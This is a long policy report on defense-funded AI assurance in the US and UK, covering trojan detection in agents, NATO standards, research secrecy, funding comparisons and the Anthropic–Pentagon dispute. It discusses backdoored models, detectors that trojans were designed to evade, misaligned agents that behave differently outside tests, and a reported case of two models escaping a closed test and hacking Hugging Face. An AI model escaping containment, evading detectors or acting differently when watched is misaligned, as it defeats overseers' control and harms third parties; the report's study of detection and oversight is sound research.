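1. They trained one clean agent and one trojaned agent to cross the lava world. The trigger was a cross of lava squares, as in TrojAI. Without it, both agents succeeded about 95% of the time.
2. They recorded 256 neurons over 1,000 episodes in which the agent could see its goal and 1,000 in which it met the trigger. The activity differed significantly between the two.
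3. They trained nine simple detectors on the activity of 64 neurons in 10,000 episodes without a trigger. Each detector learned what normal activity looks like and flagged anything else.

The detectors flagged up to 92% of the episodes with a trigger and raised false alarms in 3% of those without one. The ROC-AUC reached 0.96. When a detector raises an alarm, a self-driving car could hand control to a person.

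The detectors' training data contained no triggers, an advantage over most weight analysis. But the figures are the best results from nine detectors, and a defender without examples of the trigger couldn't tell which detector would do best. The test also covered only one trojan in a small simulated world. Even a 3% false-alarm rate would mean about 300 unnecessary handovers in every 10,000 ordinary trips.

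In principle, the same method could detect misalignment that nobody planted, since it doesn't require knowing what the bad behavior is. It does require episodes in which the agent is known to behave well. If the agent already pursued a wrong goal in those episodes, the detector would learn to treat that as normal. If the agent misbehaved only outside tests, its activity might look unusual, but it might also look unusual on any unfamiliar road.

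Researchers in both countries have continued this work. Johns Hopkins and NIST researchers built four test environments with triggers that can occur naturally (Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues, *Backdoors in DRL*, 2025). *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) uses a planning algorithm to search for the events that set off a trojan, which is similar to trigger inversion but for agents.

### NATO's principles and its certification standard

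NATO's members have agreed on six principles for military AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability is the most relevant to misalignment because it includes being able to notice unintended behavior and switch the system off. This would help only if a wrong goal showed in the system's behavior.

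NATO set up a Data and AI Review Board in 2022 to help its members apply the principles. On February 7, 2023, the board began work on a certification standard that companies and institutions could use to check their projects. The standard was due by the end of that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). In November 2024, JSP 936 still described it as in development. NATO doesn't appear to have announced its completion since then.

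A shared standard would be useful because allies exchange both AI systems and their output. Until there is one, each country has to judge AI systems for itself. Under JSP 936, a British officer who wants to use an American model must be satisfied that it meets British policy, even if the Pentagon has already tested it.

NATO's Science and Technology Organization also supports research groups of scientists from member countries, usually funded by their own governments. The groups have studied human control over AI systems and the robustness of machine learning. They can share methods but don't certify anything.

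### How Britain compares with the United States

Britain has published only the first part of JSP 936 and little about how well the policy works. The United States has published GAO's count of the Pentagon's AI uses, GAO's figures on unfilled posts, and many of TrojAI's models. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency — even allies* describes the Pentagon's responsible-AI toolkit as an interactive online checklist. The British risk toolkit, in the second part of JSP 936, is restricted.

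JSP 936 is binding on the ministry's staff, and it specifies who must approve each level of risk more clearly than the American memorandum of June 2026 does. But it is department policy rather than law, so the ministry can change it without a vote in Parliament. In the United States, Congress has written some testing requirements into law, and the Pentagon can't waive those.

American defense documents also discuss misalignment more than British ones do. DARPA's AI Forge report lists it as a reason to distrust an agent, whereas JSP 936 doesn't require testing for whether a system pursues the wrong goal or behaves differently when tested. In Britain, the AI Security Institute, part of the civilian science department, is mainly responsible for this work. It tests advanced general-purpose models and studies how they might escape human control. The ministry decides whether a system is good enough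 for a particular military task, and JSP 936 doesn't give the institute a role in that decision.

The ministry and the institute may soon work more closely. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a June letter to staff from the defense secretary and other leaders, says the ministry will work with the institute to "explore" tools that can quickly evaluate "any model, from any supplier for any task". The plan is very ambitious, since AIQ's researchers are still looking for ways to predict a model's performance even on tasks similar to those it was tested on. The letter also says the ministry aims to make frontier models available as soon as possible on networks at every classification level.

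Cooperation would be most useful for models that the ministry modifies. If the institute found no sign of misalignment in a commercial model, that result would no longer fully apply once the ministry had trained the model further on secret data and connected it to military software. The ministry's own policy wouldn't require anyone to check for misalignment again.

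## What defense-funded assurance research gets published

How much outsiders learn about defense-funded assurance research depends partly on general rules for government-funded science and partly on what each agency chooses to release. Anyone can download thousands of TrojAI's models, but Britain restricts its risk toolkit, and the Pentagon withheld the details of its medical chatbot pilot for months.

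### What the rules allow

The basic American rule dates from September 1985, when President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). Scientists feared that efforts to keep technology from adversaries would also stop the sharing of ordinary research. The directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985), defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, excluding proprietary research and industrial work such as product design. In its announcement, the White House (1985) promised that the products of fundamental research would remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If the government needs to control them, it is supposed to classify them.

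*Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, described academics' relief but warned that the directive and its cover memo left a loophole. The directive does allow restrictions that other laws require, such as export controls.

The definition is also somewhat circular. Research counts as fundamental if its results are open, so a restriction on publishing can change its status. Stanford University's *Fundamental Research* (2021) interprets the directive this way. This matters to universities because export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign student in California as an export to the student's home country. Fundamental research is exempt, but a university that lets the Pentagon block a paper could lose the exemption and might then need a license before the student could join the project.

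The Department of Defense's *Contracted Fundamental Research* (2008) applied the directive to defense contracts. For other work, a standard clause forbids contractors to release even unclassified information about a project without written approval, unless it is already public. The Pentagon also marks technical documents with one of six distribution statements:

| Statement | Who may receive the document |
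|---|---|
| A | Anyone |
| B | US government agencies |
| C | US government agencies and their contractors |
| D | The Department of Defense and its US contractors |
| E | The Department of Defense only |
| F | Only people approved by the office in charge |

All six distribution statements, A to F, can appear on unclassified documents, so an unclassified document isn't necessarily public. Many documents marked B to F contain "controlled unclassified information", which law or policy requires agencies to protect even though it isn't sensitive enough to classify.

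### One project, three documents

Suppose a university and a contractor develop a trojan detector for software that recognizes vehicles. The university tests it on public models and publishes a paper with a ROC-AUC of 0.98. The contractor then tries it on software the army is about to buy, where it scores 0.70, and writes a report that only the Pentagon and its contractors may read. During the same tests, a red team discovers a paint pattern that hides trucks from software already in use, and that result goes into a classified annex.

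Each of these decisions may be reasonable, but someone who reads only the paper will think the detector works much better than it does. At least a note in the paper that other results exist would help. In a U.S. Senate letter (2026) about access to AI models, senators asked the administration for a similar format, an unclassified answer "with a classified annex if necessary".

### TrojAI and AI Forge

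IARPA planned from the start for outsiders to use TrojAI's data and public leaderboard. The program's final report is about 400 pages long. Since May 2025, outsiders have also been able to download the program's surplus models, according to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025), which warns that some may be poorly trained. The surplus includes models whose trojans worked too rarely for the official rounds, which researchers could use to study weaker trojans.

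Publishing the data was worthwhile, but it didn't create a large outside community by itself. Reese and colleagues had hoped to involve the research community "more than was achieved". They say the data gave researchers around the world opportunities to develop new methods, but there is little public evidence of this. In the best-documented case, the Alan Turing Institute borrowed the design of a test but trained its own agents. Training small models may be easier than learning how someone else organized a huge collection.

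AI Forge may turn out to be less open than TrojAI. DARPA calls its projects fundamental research, so NSDD-189 should protect them from publication restrictions, and it wants participants to share results, preferably under an open-source license. But results could be shared within the program without being published, so an AI company taking part could receive a tool that an outside nonprofit such as ARC never sees. DARPA also asked universales whether they could handle controlled and classified work, and whether terms such as publication restrictions slow down their contracts. These questions leave open the possibility that DARPA will restrict results, though they don't establish that it will. No awards have been publicly announced, so there are no results yet to judge by.

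### The framework that the White House won't release

Tests of military equipment in use are much more secret. The Pentagon's operational testing office publishes a yearly summary, but detailed results for particular systems usually go into controlled or classified reports.

In 2026 the government began to treat some tests of commercial AI in a similar way. The White House's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), called for a classified process to measure how good AI models are at cyber operations. The head of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order explicitly doesn't authorize mandatory licensing.

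The White House finished its AI model evaluation framework by the August 1 deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the framework was unclassified but would stay private, and that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that officials went through it on August 4 with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Forlini's sources also mentioned various smaller companies, but Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the White House had mostly left out smaller and open-source developers.

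The meeting came soon after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions over five days in July. The incident gave the government good reason to want early access to new models. It also gave outsiders a reason to ask what the government would test for and what it would do if a model failed. Some industry attendees felt they had received little guidance.

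The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) set out the group's argument that the executive branch was influencing which products companies could release, without legislation or outside oversight. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) showed that the first response was 132 pages, almost completely redacted. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

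In a letter of October 30, the White House listed 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld them all. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes one as a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Another 28 were messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access to a model. The government argued that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security." One exemption it claimed for the framework applies only to properly classified information, but reports in August said the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or the reports may have been wrong. No court appears to have ruled on the government's reasons.

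The civilian testing center at NIST, now called CAISSI, may also be publishing less. In a U.S. Senate letter (2026), Senator Ted Budd cited reports that the administration had told the center to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Budd supported the NSA's involvement but asked the White House to let the center publish where possible. He pointed out that the center's work on the Chinese company DeepSeek had warned businesses about security weaknesses in models they might otherwise have used. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the center had been asked to answer informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about the center's independence.

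### Does publishing help attackers?

The best argument for secrecy is that an attacker who knows how a detector works can design a trojan to evade it, as TrojAI's own researchers did with GRASP. But openness can also help defenders. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, two teams caught trojans that evaded standard detectors, though the teams had labeled examples to learn from, which real defenders might not have.

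The argument for secrecy is stronger for systems in use. If the army learns that a paint pattern hides trucks from its drones, an enemy could easily copy the pattern, while the army may need months to retrain and test the software. Publishing the pattern before the army has replaced the software would be reckless. After that, the case for secrecy is weaker, though the same pattern may still work on other systems.

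When nobody planted a model's misalignment, there is no attacker who could read a paper and adapt. However, a published test may end up in the training data of later models and help them recognize the test. This is a good reason to keep some test questions private, even from researchers with no hostile intent.

The government could accept all of these arguments and still disclose how a testing program works. TrojAI published its rules and scoring methods but kept the test models from the competitors. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, made much the same distinction about the White House framework, telling Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works." Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the framework was still changing. The second reason is weak, since agencies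 often publish drafts and revise them.

The benefits of secrecy are hard to measure. If an enemy fails to find a weakness because the Pentagon kept it secret, the public will probably never hear about it, so the lack of public examples is not good evidence that secrecy is useless.

### What outsiders can't check

Secrecy makes it hard to tell a strong result from a weak one. TrojAI published the number of hidden models behind its perfect score on language models, so readers can see that there were only 12. The Pentagon reported 800 findings from its medical pilot but not the number of conversations, so outsiders can't interpret the figure.

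TrojAI also published its failures, such as its attempts to produce a "treacherous turn". Other laboratories can now avoid repeating those experiments or try them differently. If IARPA had released only the successful detectors, outsiders would have a much more optimistic picture of the field.

Duplicated work is a more speculative harm. A university that couldn't download TrojAI's models would have to spend a lot to build a similar collection, but the limited evidence of reuse suggests that few outsiders wanted one. Repeating work independently can also be valuable, because a second team may find a mistake in the first team's work. It is wasteful mainly when the second team doesn't know about the first.

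Secrecy also affects trust in the government's decisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which helped lead a coalition of more than 25 groups, argued that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust in the government. The framework is voluntary, but the stakes for companies are high. Forlini reported that in June, before the framework existed, the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market until the company had strengthened their security.

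### What secrecy means for transfer

If a classified program had already built a detector that worked on misaligned models, that would answer the transfer question. But the companies training those models might be unable to use the detector because they didn't know it existed.

The government could still run a secret detector on a company's model and report the result. The June order allows it to share its cyber assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". But a warning is hard to interpret without the detector's error rates. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 models are misaligned and the detector flags 9 of those 10. If it also flags 10% of the other 990, it would raise 99 false alarms, and only about 8% of its warnings would be correct. If it flags 0.1% of them, it would raise about one false alarm, and about 90% of its warnings would be correct. A company that didn't know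 the error rates couldn't tell whether to run another test or stop the release. It would also have trouble fixing the model, because it wouldn't know what the detector had found.

Information flows more easily from civilian researchers to government researchers than the reverse. Government researchers can download public models with planted goals, try classified tools on them and keep the results secret. If a tool failed, civilian researchers wouldn't find out and might try a similar method.

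Publishing a tool's general method, its error rates and its results on public models would solve most of this problem without revealing any weapon's weaknesses. The Pentagon could put the results from testing its own systems in a restricted report, as in the vehicle example.

The secrecy could also limit testing by allies. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear whether the White House framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the UK AI Security Institute might not be able to test an American model for misalignment until the model is on sale.

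## How defense assurance spending compares with civilian alignment funding

Defense agencies probably spend less on programs that are clearly about AI assurance than civilian funders spend on AI safety. They spend more if every project labeled "trustworthy AI" counts as assurance, and very little if only work that explicitly mentions misalignment counts. These comparisons are imprecise because IARPA's budget is secret, companies publish little about their own safety research, and most budget lines mix assurance with other work.

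### What defense agencies spend

The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) gives the widest official count of federal AI research by agency. In fiscal 2025, DARPA's AI research came to $323.9 million and the rest of the Defense Department's to $429.9 million. Another $100.7 million of defense money went to projects in fields such as cybersecurity that included some AI. The total is about $855 million, but most of it pays for making AI more capable or applying it to military tasks.

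Figures for individual programs are more useful, where they exist. Forecast International reports that ANSR, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, received $9.6 million in fiscal 2023, $14 million in 2024 and $19 million in 2025.

Two contracts show part of the spending on AI Quantified (AIQ), a program that looks for guarantees about language models. Kitware has $3.7 million to lead the testing, and SAM Daily lists a $1.8 million award to SRI International. Kitware mentions "a large number of performer teams", so the whole program must cost more. If ten theory teams had awards like SRI's, the program would cost about $21 million.

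BAE Systems has a $3.9 million contract for SABER, a program that attacks battlefield AI to find its weaknesses, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). AI Forge, DARPA's university program on interpretability, control and robustness, has no published funding total. DARPA and NSF announced it without a dollar figure, according to Almeida's *DARPA And NSF Quietly Stood Up A Joint Forum* (2026).

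These amounts cover different periods. If Kitware's contract lasts for AIQ's planned three years, SRI's for the first 18 months and BAE's for SABER's 24 months, they total about $4.4 million a year. Adding ANSR's $19 million brings the total to about $23 million, while using ANSR's 2026 request of $4 million instead brings it to about $8 million. DARPA's detailed budget books would probably give higher figures for AIQ and SABER than these contracts do.

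The Pentagon's operational testing budget is harder to use for this comparison because it covers every kind of military equipment and doesn't separate out AI. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) lists $348.7 million for fiscal 2025, $336.1 million for 2026, and a request of $112.4 million for 2027.

### An estimate for TrojAI

IARPA's budget is classified. By law, ODNI must disclose the total requested for national intelligence and the total Congress appropriates. In 2016 Congress appropriated $53 billion, and ExecutiveGov (2016) reported that the office refused to release any "subsidiary information", citing national security. The National Science and Technology Council lists IARPA as a participating agency, but the spending tables have no row for it.

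No total for TrojAI appears to be public either. IARPA (2024) names the four lead performers and the testing partners but gives no funding amounts. The Army handled the original competition for IARPA, so some awards may be in the Army's records rather than IARPA's.

The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019) does allow a rough estimate. It told bidders that the whole program could support 8 to 10 senior researchers at 20% of their time and 16 to 20 students or postdoctoral researchers each year. That is the equivalent of 17.6 to 22 full-time people. If each costs between $150,000 and $250,000 a year with overhead, the research teams cost

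17.6 × $150,000 = $2.6 million to 22 × $250,000 = $5.5 million a year

An IARPA official once said that testing takes about a quarter of the budget in every program. If that was true of TrojAI, its total budget was between $3.5 million and $7.3 million a year. The actual budget may well be higher, because the estimate leaves out computing costs. The estimate also reflects the original two-year plan, before IARPA extended the program.

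### What civilian funders spend

The National Science and Technology Council also reports fiscal 2025 AI research funding of $549.4 million at the National Science Foundation (NSF) and $47.1 million at NIST. Like the defense totals, these figures cover all kinds of AI research, so they are far too broad to represent alignment funding.

Figures for safety alone are less reliable. NSF planned about $20 million over two years for a program on safe learning systems that began in 2023, and Open Philanthropy provided part of the money. NIST's AI center had about $10 million in fiscal 2024. The UK AI Security Institute has had about £66 million a year, and the Alignment Project, a grant fund it leads, had grown to about £27 million by early 2026. Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million in a 2025 call for technical safety research.

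These safety figures, starred in the table, are approximate, unverified and possibly out of date, so they give only a sense of scale. The dollar amounts use an exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound.

| Item | Amount | Year | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA AI research | $324 million | FY2025 | National Science and Technology Council | All AI research |
| Other defense AI research | $430 million | FY2025 | National Science and Technology Council | All AI research, including $100 million in supplemental funds |
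| ANSR | $19 million | FY2025 | Forecast International | One year of one program |
| AIQ, testing | $3.7 million | 2025 | Kitware | One contract, probably for several years |
| AIQ, theory | $1.8 million | 2025 | SAM Daily | One of many awards |
| SABER | $3.9 million | 2026 | Military & Aerospace Electronics | One contract |
| AI Forge | $0.75–3 million or more | 2026 | DARPA | Planned cost of one project |
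| TrojAI | $3.5–7.3 million a year | 2019 plan | Estimate from the U.S. Army Research Office's staffing figures | Research and testing, without computing |
| Operational testing | $336 million | FY2026 | Department of War | All military equipment |
| NSF AI research | $549 million | FY2025 | National Science and Technology Council | All AI research |
| NIST AI research | $47 million | FY2025 | National Science and Technology Council | All AI research |
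| NSF safety program* | $20 million | 2023–24 | Unverified | Two-year total |
| NIST's AI center* | $10 million | FY2024 | Unverified | One year |
| UK AI Security Institute* | $88 million | 2025 | Unverified | One year, including research on misuse |
| Alignment Project* | $36 million | 2026 | Unverified | Whole fund |
| Open Philanthropy* | $40 million | 2025 | Unverified | One call for proposals |

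The table omits AI companies because they don't appear to publish comparable figures, but their spending could easily exceed everyone else's. A company with 100 safety researchers, at $1 million each in pay and computing, would spend $100 million a year, several times as much as the defense programs with known figures.

### How the ratio changes with the definition

In a broad comparison, civilian funding totals $148 million: $10 million a year from NSF, $10 million from NIST's center, $88 million from the British institute and $40 million from Open Philanthropy. This total excludes the Alignment Project because some of its money may already be in the institute's budget. Defense funding totals $27 million, which combines $23 million for ANSR, AIQ and SABER with the low estimate for TrojAI.

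Granted (2026), a company that helps researchers find grants, reports a much larger defense figure of $310 million, which DARPA's AI Forward initiative received in fiscal 2025. Granted describes trustworthiness as the initiative's organizing principle.

A narrower definition includes only work on hidden behavior or interpretability. It covers TrojAI and SRI's AIQ contract, which has supported research on reading and steering a model's activations. Together they cost $5 million to $9 million a year. Nobody appears to publish a civilian total for the same subjects. If these subjects received between a quarter and all of the money in Open Philanthropy's call for proposals, the total would be $10 million to $40 million.

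The narrowest definition counts only projects that name misalignment as their subject. The clearest defense example with any cost details is AICRAFT, a DARPA pilot that lends engineers to alignment researchers. Its six projects involve at least 360 hours of engineering. At an assumed $150 an hour, plus $1,000 for each researcher, they would cost about $60,000, not counting management. The Alignment Project's funding alone is about 600 times that amount.

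| What counts | Defense | Civilian | Defense money per civilian dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assurance, programs with known figures | $27 million | $148 million | 18 cents |
| AI assurance, with AI Forward as the defense total | $310 million | $148 million | $2.10 |
| Hidden behavior or interpretability | $5–9 million | $10–40 million | 12–85 cents |
| Names misalignment | $0.06 million | $36 million | 0.2 cents |
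| The same, if AI Forge funds five control projects | $7.6 million | $36 million | 21 cents |

The last row assumes one project for each of AI Forge's five original control challenges, at the first-round cap of $1.5 million. A single round of awards could therefore increase the narrowest defense figure more than a hundredfold. But several of those challenges also allow ordinary reliability research, so counting all five projects as misalignment work would overstate the total.

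Including company spending would lower every ratio in the table, and including classified spending would raise some of them. The difference between 18 cents and $2.10, however, comes entirely from how assurance is defined.

### Against all defense spending on AI

Granted's *Pentagon AI Budget Hits $13 Billion* puts the Pentagon's total AI budget at roughly $13 billion. The assurance programs with known figures equal about 0.2% of that, and everything under AI Forward equals about 2.4%. The civilian alignment total of $148 million would equal about 1.1%.

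The $13 billion is not a research budget, and buying a thousand drones costs far more than working out how to test one, so a small percentage for assurance doesn't by itself show neglect. Money for adopting AI is a better comparison. The Pentagon requested $582.6 million for fiscal 2026 for a program to speed up its use of AI and autonomy, according to HigherGov's *Alpha-1 Development Activities*. That is more than 20 times the $27 million for assurance, although some of the adoption money may also pay for testing.

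The percentages could shrink a lot in 2027. Robotics Press' *Pentagon's $54B Autonomous Warfare Bet* (2026) reports a request of about $54 billion for autonomous warfare, combining programs previously spread across the armed services. The article predicts that Congress will approve less.

### How to misread the figures

A multi-year total can be mistaken for an annual budget. DARPA's $2 billion for AI Next, an earlier research campaign, was for several years, but Forecast International writes that DARPA "devoted $2 billion in 2018" to it. DARPA's entire research budget was only about $4.4 billion in fiscal 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal budget authority for National defense (050) R&D and R&D plant*.

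In 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The $800 million total is the most the Pentagon could pay, not what it has paid. Not all of it should be counted as assurance spending either, because OpenAI's contract is for prototype AI capabilities.

HigherGov's *Information & Communications Technology* lists $364.8 million for a DARPA budget line in fiscal 2025 and nothing in the 2026 request. The line covered work matching the descriptions of AIQ, ANSR and SABER. The drop to zero doesn't mean that work ended, because many of the line's projects moved to new lines. The full $364.8 million shouldn't be counted as assurance spending either, since it also paid for quantum computing, network defense and forecasts of mineral markets.

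The Pentagon requested $4.2 billion for its own AI infrastructure in 2027, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request*, but all of it depends on a separate budget bill. Congress had not passed 2027 defense appropriations when the Congressional Research Service reviewed that year's request.

Mixing requests with earlier estimates can reverse a comparison. In the 2025 estimates, defense agencies spent about 90 cents on AI research for every dollar at NSF and NIST, including AI work in other fields. In the 2026 requests, that figure rises to $1.11 because the administration proposed cutting both sides and cutting NSF more deeply.

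The largest error in comparing defense and civilian spending comes from how programs are labeled. The $310 million for AI Forward is almost as much as the $324 million that DARPA reported for all its AI research that year. If both figures are right, the label "trustworthy" covers nearly all of DARPA's AI research, including projects that would exist even if nobody worried about trust, such as ordinary engineering to make a navigation system work in fog.

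Spending on jointly funded programs can be counted twice. NSF describes AI Forge as a joint program with DARPA, so both agencies could list the same project. Open Philanthropy's contribution to NSF's safety program could also be counted twice, as could company contributions to the Alignment Project.

### Where an extra dollar would matter

The comparison gives some support for spending extra defense money on research into hidden behavior and misalignment rather than on assurance in general. If the benefit of research grows with the logarithm of spending, each doubling of a field's budget is equally valuable, and an extra dollar is worth *k*/*S*, where *S* is the field's current funding and *k* measures how useful the research is. If *k* is the same for both fields, a dollar in a $6 million field does 50 times as much good as one in a $300 million field.

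The values of *k* probably differ, and they can't be determined from budgets. If trojan detectors seldom help with misalignment, spending more on them may do little to reduce it, even if the field is small. A field may also be small because researchers tried the obvious ideas without success.

Small amounts of funding could at least change what researchers can try. A $1.5 million AI Forge project would equal a fifth to two-fifths of TrojAI's estimated yearly cost. A million dollars would pay for about 16 more rounds of AICRAFT.

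DARPA argues that industry neglects problems with no immediate commercial use. That argument applies less to general alignment methods, because AI companies may already spend more on them than all public funders combined.

Defense funding might also replace civilian funding. If AI Forge hires a university team that a philanthropic grant would otherwise have supported, defense spending on interpretability rises by $1.5 million, but the same people do much the same research. The benefit then depends on what the philanthropist funds instead.

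## Whether AI safety researchers should take defense money

Some AI safety researchers want defense agencies to fund alignment work, while others think the money would help armed forces more than it would help safety. The dispute became more concrete in February 2026, when the US government cut off Anthropic for refusing to allow two military uses of its Claude models.

### The case for taking part

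Supporters of AICRAFT, DARPA's small alignment project, argue that armed forces will build AI systems whether or not alignment researchers help. They think a boycott would protect the researchers' consciences but make the systems more dangerous, because people who know less about alignment would do the work.

AE Studio, which runs the project, adds that the military has its own reasons to pay for alignment, since it can't field a system that hides its goals or behaves unpredictably in new conditions. The government can also fund research on a scale that philanthropists can't match, and AE Studio hopes successful pilots will persuade officials to invest much more.

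The claim about what the military can't field is too strong. In his January strategy, Hegseth accepts "imperfect alignment" for the sake of speed, so the Pentagon is evidently willing to deploy models without firm guarantees. But a general who learned that a model had a hidden goal would presumably want to replace it, which is a reason to pay for detectors.

Defense agencies also have experience that suits alignment research. TrojAI kept several teams working on one hard problem for about five years and tested their work on the assumption that an attacker was trying to fool them. Alignment methods also have to reach the military to be useful there, for example when a defense ministry retrains a commercial model on secret data.

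### The case against

When AE Studio advertised AICRAFT, an opponent of war compared the advertisement to an oil company recruiting at an environmental conference for help with cleaner drilling. The critic thought armed forces were the worst possible actors when it came to misusing AI, and therefore that a system aligned only with its military operators would not be safe. In the critic's view, it would also need firm principles of its own, such as respect for peace and the law.

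A defender of the project replied that AICRAFT is basic research, which the Pentagon funds under a different budget category from more applied work. Refusing it on principle would mean refusing basic alignment research in general.

Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, reject that justification. They studied Pentagon calls for research proposals from 2007 to 2023 and argue that the label "basic research" offers researchers "shelter from significant moral questions". One call labeled basic research was for an "Internet of Battlefield Things" and offered a path to applied funding. Another, for historically Black colleges and universities, suggested that research on laser sensing could help direct artillery.

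Critics also worry about whom a "controllable" system would obey. DARPA's AI Forge report focuses mostly on the operator's intentions, so a technique that makes a model easier to correct could also make it easier to misuse. Restrictions on publication and ownership could keep the technique from people who would use it for other purposes.

International cooperation might suffer too. A Chinese laboratory has little reason to trust a safety test that the Pentagon paid for, and AI Forge's lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents. This objection is plausible, but there is little direct evidence of how much military funding has reduced cooperation on AI safety.

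### Google and Project Maven

Google employees had a similar argument in 2018 over Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage. Thousands of them signed a letter to the chief executive that began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

Maven continued without Google and became a central project for Palantir, as Widder and colleagues note. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025. By June 2026 the Pentagon was testing Google's models, along with OpenAI's and xAI's, as replacements for Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

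### What Anthropic and the Pentagon demanded

Unlike the Google protesters, Anthropic wanted to work with the military. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described these limits as purely contractual in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see directly how the military used Claude.

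In fall 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its restrictions on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

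Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said no supplier would have a veto over the department. He warned that if Anthropic didn't accept the Pentagon's terms by February 27, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience".

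The Pentagon denied wanting to do either of the things Anthropic had ruled out. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports. If so, Anthropic's limits would have hardly restricted the Pentagon at the time. The two sides mainly disagreed about who would decide what was allowed if the law or the Pentagon's plans changed.

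Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, defended the government's position. Thayer (2026) wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, "A company may criticize the government and decline its business," but he objected to a crucial supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. This is a serious argument because voters can remove a president who misuses an AI system but not a company's chief executive.

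### What the government did

On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March, he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave the reasons in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also complained that Anthropic had questioned the use of its technology in an active operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links this complaint to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested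 there had been a misunderstanding.

The government feared a backdoor in Claude, the kind of threat TrojAI studied, but had no evidence of one. After delivering a model, Anthropic could not change it, shut it down or read the military's prompts. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. This was sensible, because no existing detector can rule out a trojan in any large language model, including those that would replace Claude.

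Officials also acted as if they still wanted Anthropic's help. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" on contract language. By April, government officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and the press reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun using it.

### Two courts, two results

Anthropic sued in two courts because each law has its own route for appeals. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on August 27. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing. She also found that the designation exceeded the law at issue, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system. Lin noted that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

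The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on September 25 by a vote of two to one. The law behind it covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. They also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI safety.

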